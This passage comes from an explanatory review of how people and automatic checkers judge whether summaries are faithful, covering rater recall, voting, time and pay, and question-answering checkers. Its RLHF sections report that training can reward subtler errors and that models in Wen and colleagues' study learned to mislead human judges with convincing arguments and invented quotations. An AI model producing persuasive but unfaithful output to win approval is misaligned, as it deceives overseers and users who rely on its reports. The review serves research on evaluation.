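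GPT-4 also suggested errors that were not real, because its prompt required it to name a possible inconsistency in every summary and did not let it answer that there was none. The raters therefore saw suggested inconsistencies for faithful summaries too, and had to write why they agreed or disagreed with each. They then flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries.

One such summary called a character named Hope the victim of a curse. GPT-4 listed three objections, all of them wrong. The raters rejected two but accepted the third, that Hope was not a victim because the curse was aimed at her father. Yet Hope says in the story that the curse condemned her "to this life". The objection relies on a narrow reading that sounds careful, and a rater who has just read it may not go back to look for the line that contradicts it.

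Two other kinds of help did worse in trials on the older models' 33 summaries. In one trial, raters read Claude's critique of each summary before judging it. They caught about a third of the 25 unfaithful summaries and had a balanced accuracy of 49%, about the same as guessing. Upwork raters who gave a yes/no verdict without help caught 12 of the 25 and had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The critiques may have reassured raters who would otherwise have kept looking. In one critique, Claude correctly noted that a character agreed to rehab too early in the summary, but called the error minor and concluded that the summary was consistent with the story.

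In the other trial, raters read one possible inconsistency with arguments for and against it. They caught 16 of the 25 unfaithful summaries but wrongly flagged three of the eight faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. The samples are small, but the kind of help raters get seems to matter a good deal.

### Crowd workers compared with experts

Researchers had reasons to doubt Mechanical Turk workers' judgements of summaries long before language models were writing the summaries. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) had workers repeat an expert evaluation of eight summarisers on 44 news topics. One summariser was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. The experts ranked it first for language but sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first for both.

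Two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in their scores, and differences between summarisers only 5%. Even when the same expert unknowingly scored two identical summaries, the scores matched only just over half the time. The workers saw other people's summaries of the articles instead of the articles, so the study did not test whether they could find unsupported claims. But it does suggest that untrained raters rely heavily on how well a summary reads.

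In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked raters about faithfulness, which they called consistency. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated 16 programs' summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5 for consistency and three other qualities. The workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, but the correlation between their average scores and the experts' was close to 0. The scores for three summaries of an article about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how the two groups differed on consistency.

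| Summary | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Says that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive ("caught on camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The crowd workers rated the summary with the absurd error as more consistent than the accurate but repetitive one. Their scores for the four qualities also tended to rise and fall together, so each worker may have based all four on one general impression. They agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores.

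The near-zero correlation may make the workers look somewhat worse than they were. Experts gave most of the programs an average consistency score above 4.6 out of 5, and when nearly all summaries get the same high score, there is little variation for the workers' scores to correlate with.

Falke et al. had better results with crowd workers. Two people from their laboratory and 14 crowd workers labelled the same 140 sentences from 50 summaries. A statistical model merged the crowd workers' labels, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be reliable. The merged labels agreed substantially with the laboratory's when three workers were used, and agreement levelled off at a kappa of 0.74 with nine.

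Their task was easier because many of the summary sentences were close copies of the source. The screen also highlighted the source sentence that shared the most words with the one under review, so the workers rarely had to search. Highlighting should help raters find errors such as a swapped name, but it could mislead them when the highlighted sentence appears to support the summary and a different one contradicts it.

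These workers may also have missed a fair number of errors. With nine workers per summary, Falke and colleagues found errors in 25% of Bottom-Up's summaries, compared with the 62% that Pagnoni and colleagues later found in the same collection with three trained workers and a list of error types. Part of the difference must come from other causes, such as the different articles and the bad grammar that Pagnoni's group counted, but the list probably helped too.

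Screening workers in advance does not solve the problem on its own. *SummEval* got its result despite using approval thresholds, and *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of how to find good Mechanical Turk workers for summarisation, considers a simple qualification filter insufficient. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) hired 124 native English speakers on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, to mark errors in one-sentence hotel descriptions written by a language model. They ran three pilot studies first and promised a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which was a line about views of the Hudson River in a summary of a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks.

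These workers' main mistake was marking too much. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found nothing wrong with 32. The problem was worse for longer hotel descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a detail in the source marked it as an error. A failed search can therefore lead raters to reject a supported claim, or to accept an unsupported one because they assume the support is somewhere in the source.

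Experts miss errors too, as Subbiah and her co-authors did with 17 unfaithful summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) concludes that language models can notice subtle inconsistencies that human annotators overlooked, even in collections labelled by a majority vote of several experts. But the people who settled conflicts between the models and the annotators often disagreed with each other, partly over what counts as a hallucination. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* builds on an existing collection of summaries whose errors people had explained. Its researchers found that the explanations often left errors out, so they had a language model suggest more and checked its suggestions themselves.

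Models do not always find more unsupported claims than people do. For one collection of CNN summaries, Zhang and colleagues report that human annotators judged 28% of a sample of 25 to contain both faithful and unfaithful sentences, while five LLM judges put the share for the whole collection at 14% on average. The human sample is too small for the exact gap to mean much, but the models did miss subtle errors there. Human recall can also be far lower than in the story experiment. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that recall on medical chatbot answers ranged from 12% to 37% between groups of annotators.

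### What voting does to missed errors

Most studies have several raters judge each summary and take a majority vote. This removes one person's stray flags, but it also removes real errors that only one person noticed. If each of three raters catches an error with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

- all three catch it with probability *r*³,
- at least two catch it with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³, and
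- at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)³.

| Recall of one rater | All three must flag | Two of three must flag | One flag is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 89.6% | 99.2% |

A majority vote catches more errors than a single rater only if each rater catches more than half of them. If each rater catches 40%, a majority vote catches 35% with three raters, 32% with five and 27% with nine. Requiring all three raters to agree, as Maynez and colleagues did for each word, misses almost half of the errors even when each rater catches 80%.

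Counting every flag also increases the number of false flags. Suppose three raters check 1,000 sentences, 100 of them unfaithful, and each rater catches 40% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful sentences. A majority vote finds about 35 errors and adds 7 false flags, for a precision of 84%. If one flag is enough, the raters find 78 errors but add 128 false flags, and precision drops to 38%. Someone then has to review about 207 sentences to separate the real errors from the false flags, which is still far less work than rereading all 1,000. Subbiah and her co-authors did much the same when they reviewed the flags from the hybrid protocol.

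In practice, raters tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose each rater catches 75% of one half of the errors and 5% of the other half, which again averages 40%. A majority vote now finds 43% of the errors, compared with 35% if the raters were independent. But counting every flag finds only 56% instead of 78%, because all three raters miss most of the hard errors. Adding more raters who work the same way would then help little. In the story experiment, changing how people looked for errors helped more.

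### What low recall does to a reported error rate

Errors that raters miss count as faithful text, so they lower the rate that a study reports. Let *π* be the true share of unfaithful summaries, *r* the raters' recall, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that they wrongly flag. The reported share is

*q* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Solving for the true share gives

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

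With no false flags, the true rate is *q*/*r*. For example, if a study reports a rate of 12% and its raters have a recall of 60%, the true rate is 20%. When errors are rare, even a small share of false flags noticeably changes the estimated true rate, as the table shows for raters with a recall of 40%.

| True rate | Reported, no false flags | Reported, *f* = 2% | Reported, *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
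| 2% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 19.0% |

The reported error rate is too low when many summaries are unfaithful, because raters miss more errors than they wrongly flag. For current models with low error rates, false flags can outnumber missed errors and push the reported rate above the true one. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians flagged 1.47% of sentences in medical summaries. If they caught 60% of the errors and made no false flags, the true rate would be about 2.5%. If they also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the good sentences, it would be about 1.6%.

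Few studies report enough to make this correction. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination, 31 of them on summarisation. Only 22 described any steps to ensure the quality of the ratings, and 27 gave no figure for agreement between raters, though agreement does not measure recall. Researchers can estimate recall by planting known errors in the summaries, but planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate tends to be too high. A second group of raters using a different method gives a better idea of what the first group missed.

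Low recall can also rank models in the wrong order. If one model has errors in 20% of its summaries and raters catch 60% of those summaries, its reported error rate is 12%. A model with errors in 25% of its summaries looks better, at 10%, if its errors are subtler and raters catch only 40% of the summaries that contain them. Subbiah and her co-authors expect newer models' errors to become harder to find, though their data only weakly support this. The sentence-by-sentence raters caught 15 of the 25 unfaithful summaries by the older models (60%) and 20 of the 35 by the newer ones (57%).

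### How missed errors distort the scores of checkers

When a checker finds an error that the raters missed, the reference labels count its flag as a mistake, which lowers its measured precision. The story experiment shows how large this effect can be. FABLES, one of the checkers tested, has one language model split the summary into claims and GPT-4 judge each of them. It flagged 45 summaries. According to the sentence-by-sentence raters' labels, 24 of those flags were right and 21 wrong, a precision of 53%. According to the merged labels from all three sets, 35 were right and 10 wrong, a precision of 78%. So about half of its apparent false alarms were on summaries that did contain an error, although the checker may have flagged some of them for a different reason.

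The merged labels also included errors that FABLES had missed, which lowered the checker's recall from 69% to 58%. The two changes almost cancelled out in the checker's balanced accuracy, which went from 67.1% to 65.3%. The comparison with people changed much more. On the first set of labels, the authors scored 68.7%, less than two points above the checker, so a reader could have concluded that the checker was as good as an expert. On the merged labels, the authors scored 85.8%, but this overstates their lead because every error they flagged was counted as correct when the labels were merged.

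| Checker, by the merged labels | Unfaithful summaries flagged (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES | 35 | 10 | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, one yes/no question | 21 | 7 | 57.8% |
| Claude 3, one yes/no question | 5 | 0 | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for the task | 48 | 31 | 46.9% |

FABLES flagged the same number of unfaithful summaries as the three raters who checked sentence by sentence. When asked for a single verdict on each summary, Claude 3 passed 95% of them, nearly as many as the Mechanical Turk workers passed in the first test. MiniCheck caught most of the unfaithful summaries only because it flagged almost everything.

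## What makes raters miss errors

Comparing groups of raters shows how many errors people miss but gives little evidence of why, because the groups usually differ in several ways at once. To find a cause, researchers have to change one condition, such as the tone of the text or the time allowed, and see whether the raters' verdicts change. Few such experiments use only summaries, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as proofreading.

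### A confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people overlook more errors in text that sounds confident. Five language models, all now old, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. They did this either normally or with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The experiment used 1,500 outputs. The paper does not report how many were summaries, but an even split would make it 500.

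Crowd workers then said whether each output contained each of seven types of error. "Inconsistency" meant that the output misrepresented or changed information in the request, which for a summary includes the article. "Factuality" meant that the output said something false about the world, which the workers could check online. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers judged a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs marked as wrong, excluding refusals.

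| Tone | Inconsistency: crowd workers | Inconsistency: experts | Factuality: crowd workers | Factuality: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Most assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

As the tone of the outputs became more assertive, the crowd workers marked fewer errors and the experts marked more. If every output the workers flagged was in fact inconsistent and the experts' sample was typical, the workers caught 58% of the inconsistent outputs in the cautious tone, 33% in the normal tone and 13% in the most assertive tone.

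The evidence from the experts is weak. Their percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the rise from 14.6% to 19.3% would be a difference between 7 outputs and 11. The crowd workers judged about five times as many outputs, so the fall in their rates is less likely to be due to chance.

The meaning of the fall is less clear, because the overall rates don't show whether the workers flagged the same outputs as the experts. Some of the extra flags on cautious text may have been false, since workers may distrust hesitant writing even when it is right. So although tone clearly affected how readily the workers flagged a text, it may not have affected how well they could tell faithful text from unfaithful text.

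Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowd workers reported inconsistency about a quarter as often as experts did, for both simple and complex outputs.

Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors well either. In an earlier round with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an output that answered a different request, and the workers rated it below the output shown beside it more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped outputs, although neither depends on the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their answers to unrelated questions. A good first impression could do the same, which would fit the results in *SummEval*, where crowd workers' scores for four separate qualities tended to rise and fall together.

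A rater who misses an error may have noticed something odd and dismissed it, or may never have noticed anything. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers used EEG to record the brain activity of 27 people as they read text written by a language model. Brain responses to hallucinated words differed from responses to other words only when the reader recognised the hallucination. This suggests that readers never registered the errors they missed, though an experiment with 27 people could easily miss a faint response. If so, telling raters to be stricter won't help much with such errors, because raters have no doubts to act on.

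### Time and pay

Hardly any studies seem to have varied the time limit or pay of people who check summaries against a source. The closest experiment on pay is about proofreading. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers look for them for a base payment of $0.50.

Workers offered a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.3 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus. Paying the extra $1 unconditionally had the same effect. Workers who knew that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base payment found 1.5 fewer, so fear of having their work rejected is probably part of their usual motivation. In a follow-up experiment, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference.

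Tripling the pay led workers to find 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes, a modest gain of 6.5 percentage points in recall. Workers who took longer also found more mistakes, 0.42 more for each extra minute, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be slower.

Bonuses did not improve accuracy on a different task, transcribing heavily accented speech. Workers got about 75% of the words right with or without a bonus, and those who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve results only on tasks where more effort would improve them.

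More effort should help raters catch a wrong date, which most would recognise once they reached the right line of the source. It should probably help less when attentive raters share a misreading, as when all three missed the invented dream of love in the Valentine's Day story.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much time participants had. Those with enough time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than those under time pressure. But among participants with enough time, those who could consult a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who had no model. More time may therefore do little for raters who leave the judging to a language model.

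A tight time limit probably lowers recall for summaries too, especially with long sources. But there is no good estimate of how much recall a rater gains from an extra five minutes.

### When ratings train the model

Missed errors do more harm when developers use ratings to train a model, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose between two of them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. No step measures faithfulness itself, so training does not penalise errors that raters overlook.

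A little algebra shows what this rewards. Suppose that an approved summary earns 1 and a rejected one 0. Let *r* again be the raters' recall, *f* the share of faithful summaries that they wrongly reject, and *π* the share of the model's summaries that are unfaithful. The average reward is

(1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) + *π*(1 − *r*) = 1 − *f* − *π*(*r* − *f*).

The gain from removing errors is therefore proportional to *r* − *f*, so there is no gain if raters reject faithful and unfaithful summaries equally often.

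Suppose that raters catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and wrongly reject 5% of faithful summaries. The average reward is then 0.20 for a summary with an obvious error, 0.80 for one with a subtle error and 0.95 for a faithful one. Turning an obvious error into a subtle one raises the reward by 0.60, while correcting the subtle error adds only another 0.15. If raters also like the extra detail that an invented claim provides, the unfaithful summary can get a higher reward than the faithful one.

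*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks other than summarisation. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after the model's training.

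| Task | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 | 18.3 |

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" that Wen and colleagues report are in percentage points. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong outputs rose by half or more in each row. The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model barely improved at either task. With the first reward model, the share of all verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so people choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

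The time limits were the same before and after training, so the experiment did not measure the effect of time pressure. It must have mattered, though, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and nobody can read that properly in three minutes. The raters used all their time in both conditions, so they probably didn't simply try less hard with the trained model.

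The outputs themselves had changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start out defending one option and end up defending the other. Afterwards the arguments held together better, and their invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. The trained programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test that the students wrote. (The programming reward was itself a pass on the two easiest tests for each problem.)

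### A dispute over the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it only for sounding right. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so the model could learn to sound correct but had little chance of learning to be correct.

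Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. However, correctness no longer fell as the reward went up, as it had in their rerun of the original setup. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason for the original result.

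Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That fairly describes many raters, and it may be the most useful way to interpret the experiment for summaries. Someone who judges a summary without opening the source has the same information as that reward model, and a system trained on such ratings would learn much the same behavior.

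Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so the human results have not been overturned. They also doubt that the flaws they found in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut off, explain most of the effect there. But the experiment no longer supports a claim about how much harder ordinary, well-run training makes errors to see. The reading figures of 23.5 and 24.1 points are probably too high as estimates of that effect.

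Training could favour a confident tone in the same way. In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models did at equal quality. The developer of one of those models had also tuned it on preference scores, but by a different method. This comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways.

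### Long sources and small units

A longer source gives a rater more to search and remember, but raters can still catch most errors in summaries of long texts. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) altered 50 clauses in summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long, by swapping a name or reversing the meaning, and mixed them with 50 unaltered clauses. Freelancers judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Even if every mistake was a missed error, they caught 86% of the altered clauses. By comparison, the raters who checked much shorter stories sentence by sentence caught only 58% of the unfaithful summaries.

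The planted errors were an easy kind, and the raters always knew which clause to check. They also seem to have had as long as they liked. They spent a median of 116 seconds per clause on the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds across all clauses, because they got to know the story as they went along.

Highlighting the relevant passages in the source did not make raters more accurate. Accuracy was 92% whether a program or the researchers chose the highlights, although both kinds saved time on the first few clauses. Nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway.

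Raters also had to search beyond the highlights before they could confidently reject a clause. A rater can approve a claim after finding one matching passage, but has to check the whole source to show that a claim has no support. The extra work of rejecting a claim therefore grows with the length of the source, which may be one reason hurried raters approve unsupported claims.

Krishna and colleagues also compared clause-by-clause judging with a single score for the whole summary, the method used in 37 of the 44 earlier papers with human evaluations of long summaries. For each method, three raters judged each of the same 120 summaries. With clause-by-clause judging, the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. For biomedical summaries in which the program could not copy long phrases,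 it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

These figures measure agreement on the clause-by-clause score, which is the percentage of clauses a rater accepts. Raters can agree on the score while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong. If a summary has 20 clauses, and one rater rejects the third and seventh while another rejects the twelfth and eighteenth, both give it 90, so the spread is zero.

There is little evidence on whether smaller units help raters find more errors. In the story experiment, freelancers who judged the older models' summaries sentence by sentence caught three more of the 25 unfaithful ones than others who gave one verdict per summary. That difference is small, and the two groups had different people and different voting rules. Smaller units probably help because they stop raters from skipping sentences, but they can't help a rater who reads the right sentence and misunderstands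 it.

Judging a summary clause by clause also takes more work. Judging only a random half of the clauses gives nearly the same ranking of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores), but it increases the spread between raters by 30% to 40%. This shortcut made sense when summaries had many errors. If only one clause has an error, a random half will leave that clause out half the time, however careful the rater is.

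### Marking errors and counting them

Some studies ask raters how many errors a text contains but not where they are. In *A bad way to measure hallucination*, Reiter collects results from several runs of one such protocol. Raters saw the statistics of a basketball game and four sentences from a report on it, and counted the correct and incorrect facts. These reports are written from data, so the source is a table instead of a document. The figures below are all for reports by human sportswriters.

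| Run | Errors per four-sentence extract |
|---|---|
| Original study, Mechanical Turk workers | 0.07 |
| First repeat, Mechanical Turk workers | 0.66 |
| Second repeat, Mechanical Turk workers | 1.525 |
| Second repeat, colleagues and students, on some of the texts | 0.0625 |

The highest count is 24 times the lowest. Reiter estimates the true figure at around 0.5, scaled down from the 1.58 errors per complete report found in a more careful study. If that is right, the original workers and the academics both missed most of the errors, and the workers in the second repeat counted many that weren't there. The academics' figure amounts to one error in 16 extracts and may rest on a small sample, but it is no evidence that educated raters make up for a bad protocol.

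One of the sentences shows why counts vary so much. It says that the Warriors "were able to pull away in the end" because they outscored the Nuggets 42–25 over the last 12 minutes. In fact the score for that period was 25–25, and the Warriors lost. Reiter counts the score, the claim that they outscored the Nuggets and the claim that they pulled away as three separate errors, while a rater who looks only for wrong numbers would count one.

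If raters mark the words that are wrong, a researcher can see which of these readings they followed and correct the instructions. A bare count of 1 could mean that the rater grouped the three errors together or noticed only one of them. Reiter recommends having raters mark errors first and then counting the marks. He helped develop such a protocol, so he is not a neutral judge, and his comparison does not use the same raters and texts for both methods. Still, a spread this wide is reason enough to distrust bare counts.

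### When raters flag too much

Marking can also be unreliable. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, most of the crowd workers failed at least one attention check and many of their marks were wrong, even though passing the checks added £4.60 an hour to their base pay of £8.

The difficulty of the task was probably part of the problem. In an earlier round, 30 people judged each hotel description as a whole by choosing from four labels, and about two thirds passed the single attention check. At that rate, about 44% would pass two checks if passing one didn't affect the odds of passing the other. Only 24% passed both checks when they had to mark the errors, though the checks may not have been equally hard.

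Two workers marked each description in the later round, and the words they marked overlapped by only about 28% to 38%, even when the researchers ignored the type of error. The descriptions were also meant to flatter, so workers had to decide where praise ended and a false claim began. Praise such as "a local gem" did not count as an error even if nothing in the source supported it.

The workers marked at least one error in 42% of the descriptions. The true share was probably much lower, unless the workers also missed many errors that nobody reviewed. The experts judged that only 2 of the 60 passages they reviewed could seriously harm the company, for example by leading to a demand for compensation.

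Hosking and colleagues' workers flagged far too little and the hotel workers flagged too much, although both groups came from Prolific. The wording of the task may explain some of the difference. Hosking's workers had to say whether an output misrepresented or changed information from the request, and someone who looks for a detail and doesn't find it can easily answer no. The hotel workers had a label for "non-checkable" content, meaning information that the source does not include, so a worker who didn't find a detail would flag it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, although it would be cheap to give two groups of raters the same summaries with the two wordings.

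## Checking a summary by asking questions about it

If a summary is faithful, a question about its content should have the same answer in the summary and in the source. Several automatic checkers use this idea. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built one called QAGS, and Durmus and colleagues published another, FEQA, in the same year. Both rely on reading-comprehension models, which answer a question from a given passage. Plenty of training data already existed for that task, so neither checker needed a large collection of summaries with labelled errors.

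### From phrases to a score

Most versions of the method work in six steps:

1. The program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "a manhole cover". Each one is the expected answer to a question.
2. A question-writing model reads the summary and one of these phrases, and writes a question that the phrase answers.
3. A reading model tries to answer the question from the summary. If it can't, the question is probably badly written, and the program drops it.
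4. The reading model answers the remaining questions from the source, or reports that the source has no answer.
5. The program compares each answer from the source with the answer from the summary.
6. It averages the results.

In QAGS, the score of a summary *S* with source *D* is

(1/*K*) Σᵢ F1(*A*(*q*ᵢ, *D*), *A*(*q*ᵢ, *S*)),

where *K* is the number of questions and *A*(*q*ᵢ, *D*) and *A*(*q*ᵢ, *S*) are the answers to question number *i* from the source and from the summary. F1 measures how many words the two answers share. If one has *m* words, the other has *n*, and *c* words occur in both, then

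F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*).

Identical answers score 1, and answers without a common word score 0. A question that has no answer in the source also scores 0.

The SummEval collection includes an article about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover at Buckingham Palace. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives a summary of it that places the accident at St James's Palace instead. The table shows three questions that a checker might ask about this summary. The word counts leave out "a" and "the", as is usual.

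| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the guard slip on? | a manhole cover | a manhole cover | 4/4 = 1 |
| Where did the guard slip? | St James's Palace | Buckingham Palace | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Who slipped on a manhole cover? | the Queen's Guard | a Buckingham Palace guard | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The average is 0.6. The error is obvious to anyone who reads the two answers to the question about the place, but it is less clear from the score. The wrong palace gets 0.4 because both answers contain the word "Palace", and the last question also gets 0.4 although both answers refer to the same guard. With the right palace, the summary would still score only 0.8. A user who wants a yes/no verdict therefore has to set a threshold below 1, and the best threshold depends on how freely the summariser rewords things.

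### How the versions differ

QAGS and FEQA differ mainly in how they write questions. The question-writing model in QAGS learned from questions that crowd workers had asked about CNN articles. It writes ten questions for each of ten phrases, and after filtering, QAGS keeps the 20 with the highest probability. FEQA's model learned from sentences paired with questions, so it mostly rearranges the summary's words. Given "Sally was born in 1958" with the year marked, it should write "When was Sally born?" FEQA then takes the marked phrase as the summary's answer.

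QuestEval adds questions about the source, to test whether the summary leaves out anything important. It therefore calculates two scores. The support score is the average F1 for questions about the summary, much as in QAGS. The coverage score is

Σ *W*(*q*) *P*(*q*) / Σ *W*(*q*),

where the sums run over the questions about the source, *P*(*q*) is the estimated probability that the summary contains an answer to question *q*, and *W*(*q*) is a weight for the importance of the question. Another model sets the weights, having learned which questions human-written summaries tend to answer. (Scialom and colleagues call the two scores precision and recall, but neither is a share of errors.)

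The final score is the harmonic mean of support and coverage, so it is a poor measure of faithfulness alone. A short summary with a perfect support score of 1 and a coverage score of 0.3 gets 0.46, while a longer one with support of 0.8 and coverage of 0.6 gets 0.69, even if its lower support comes from an invented claim. In Scialom and colleagues' own tests, the support score matched human judgements of faithfulness better than the combined score did.

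*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) changes how the program compares answers. It is designed to recognise that "LA" and "Los Angeles" are the same place even though they share no words. Q² puts the question in front of each answer and uses an entailment model to decide whether the source's version implies the summary's version. The pair scores 1 if the source's version implies the summary's, and 0 if the two conflict or the source has no answer. If the model finds neither implication nor conflict, Q² uses F1 instead.

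Honovich and colleagues built Q² for chatbots and tested it on replies that were meant to follow a passage from Wikipedia, so its results may not carry over to summaries. It classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 73.1% when it used only F1. The full version did better only because it wrongly flagged fewer faithful replies, 32.1% instead of 44.8%. It also caught fewer unfaithful ones, 86.7% instead of 91.0%.

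### Which components matter

QAGS can fail when it generates a question, answers it, or compares the answers. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 of the questions it had generated about XSum summaries, together with their answers. About 9% of the questions made no sense. The reading model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article, but fewer than 2% from the one-sentence summary. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but their wording differed too much for F1 to match them. For example, when asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, so a correct statement scored 0.

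Durmus and colleagues got a somewhat better result for FEQA. Of 100 sampled questions, about 94% were sound, and the reading model handled 78% properly. It made more mistakes on long articles.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the components systematically in *QAFactEval*. They searched for the best combination on SummaC, a benchmark of six collections of labelled summaries, then replaced one component at a time. The best combination, which they named QAFactEval, had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the data used for this search.

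| Component in QAFactEval | Replacement | Balanced accuracy with the replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about all noun phrases | Names only | 66.4 |
| Question writer (BART) trained on rearranged sentences | BART trained on questions about Wikipedia | 74.3 |
| | T5, a smaller model, trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0 |
| Large reading model | The weakest of four alternatives | 75.7 |
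| Compares answers with a model trained on human ratings | F1 | 71.7 |
| | Exact match | 68.4 |
| Drops questions the summary can't answer, and gives 0 if the source can't | Neither | 67.4 |

Restricting the questions to names hurt results the most, since summaries averaged only about three names but more than ten noun phrases. The preferred question-writing model produced clumsy questions of about 17 words or word pieces, compared with about 10 for the other models. The extra words came from the summary and apparently helped the reading model find the right passage.

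Fabbri and colleagues compared reading models but kept the same one throughout to decide whether the source had an answer at all. The alternatives could therefore differ only on questions that this model had already judged answerable, which may explain why the choice mattered so little even though a reading model had made so many mistakes in QAGS. When the researchers stopped giving unanswerable questions a score of 0, balanced accuracy fell to 72.1%. So a checker seems to depend more on recognising that an answer is missing than on extracting the right words when there is one.

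The results for Q² fit this explanation. In Honovich and colleagues' data, 55% to 62% of the questions generated from unfaithful replies had no answer in the source, compared with 10% to 15% of those from faithful ones.

QAFactEval can also wrongly report that an article doesn't answer a question. In one example, an article says that the band Twisted Sister will perform two shows in honour of a late member. The summary says "The band will perform two shows", and the checker generates a question about who will perform them. The reading model finds no answer in the article, so the statement scores 0 even though it is faithful. Without the rule for unanswerable questions, the model would return "Twisted Sister" and the statement would score 0.80.

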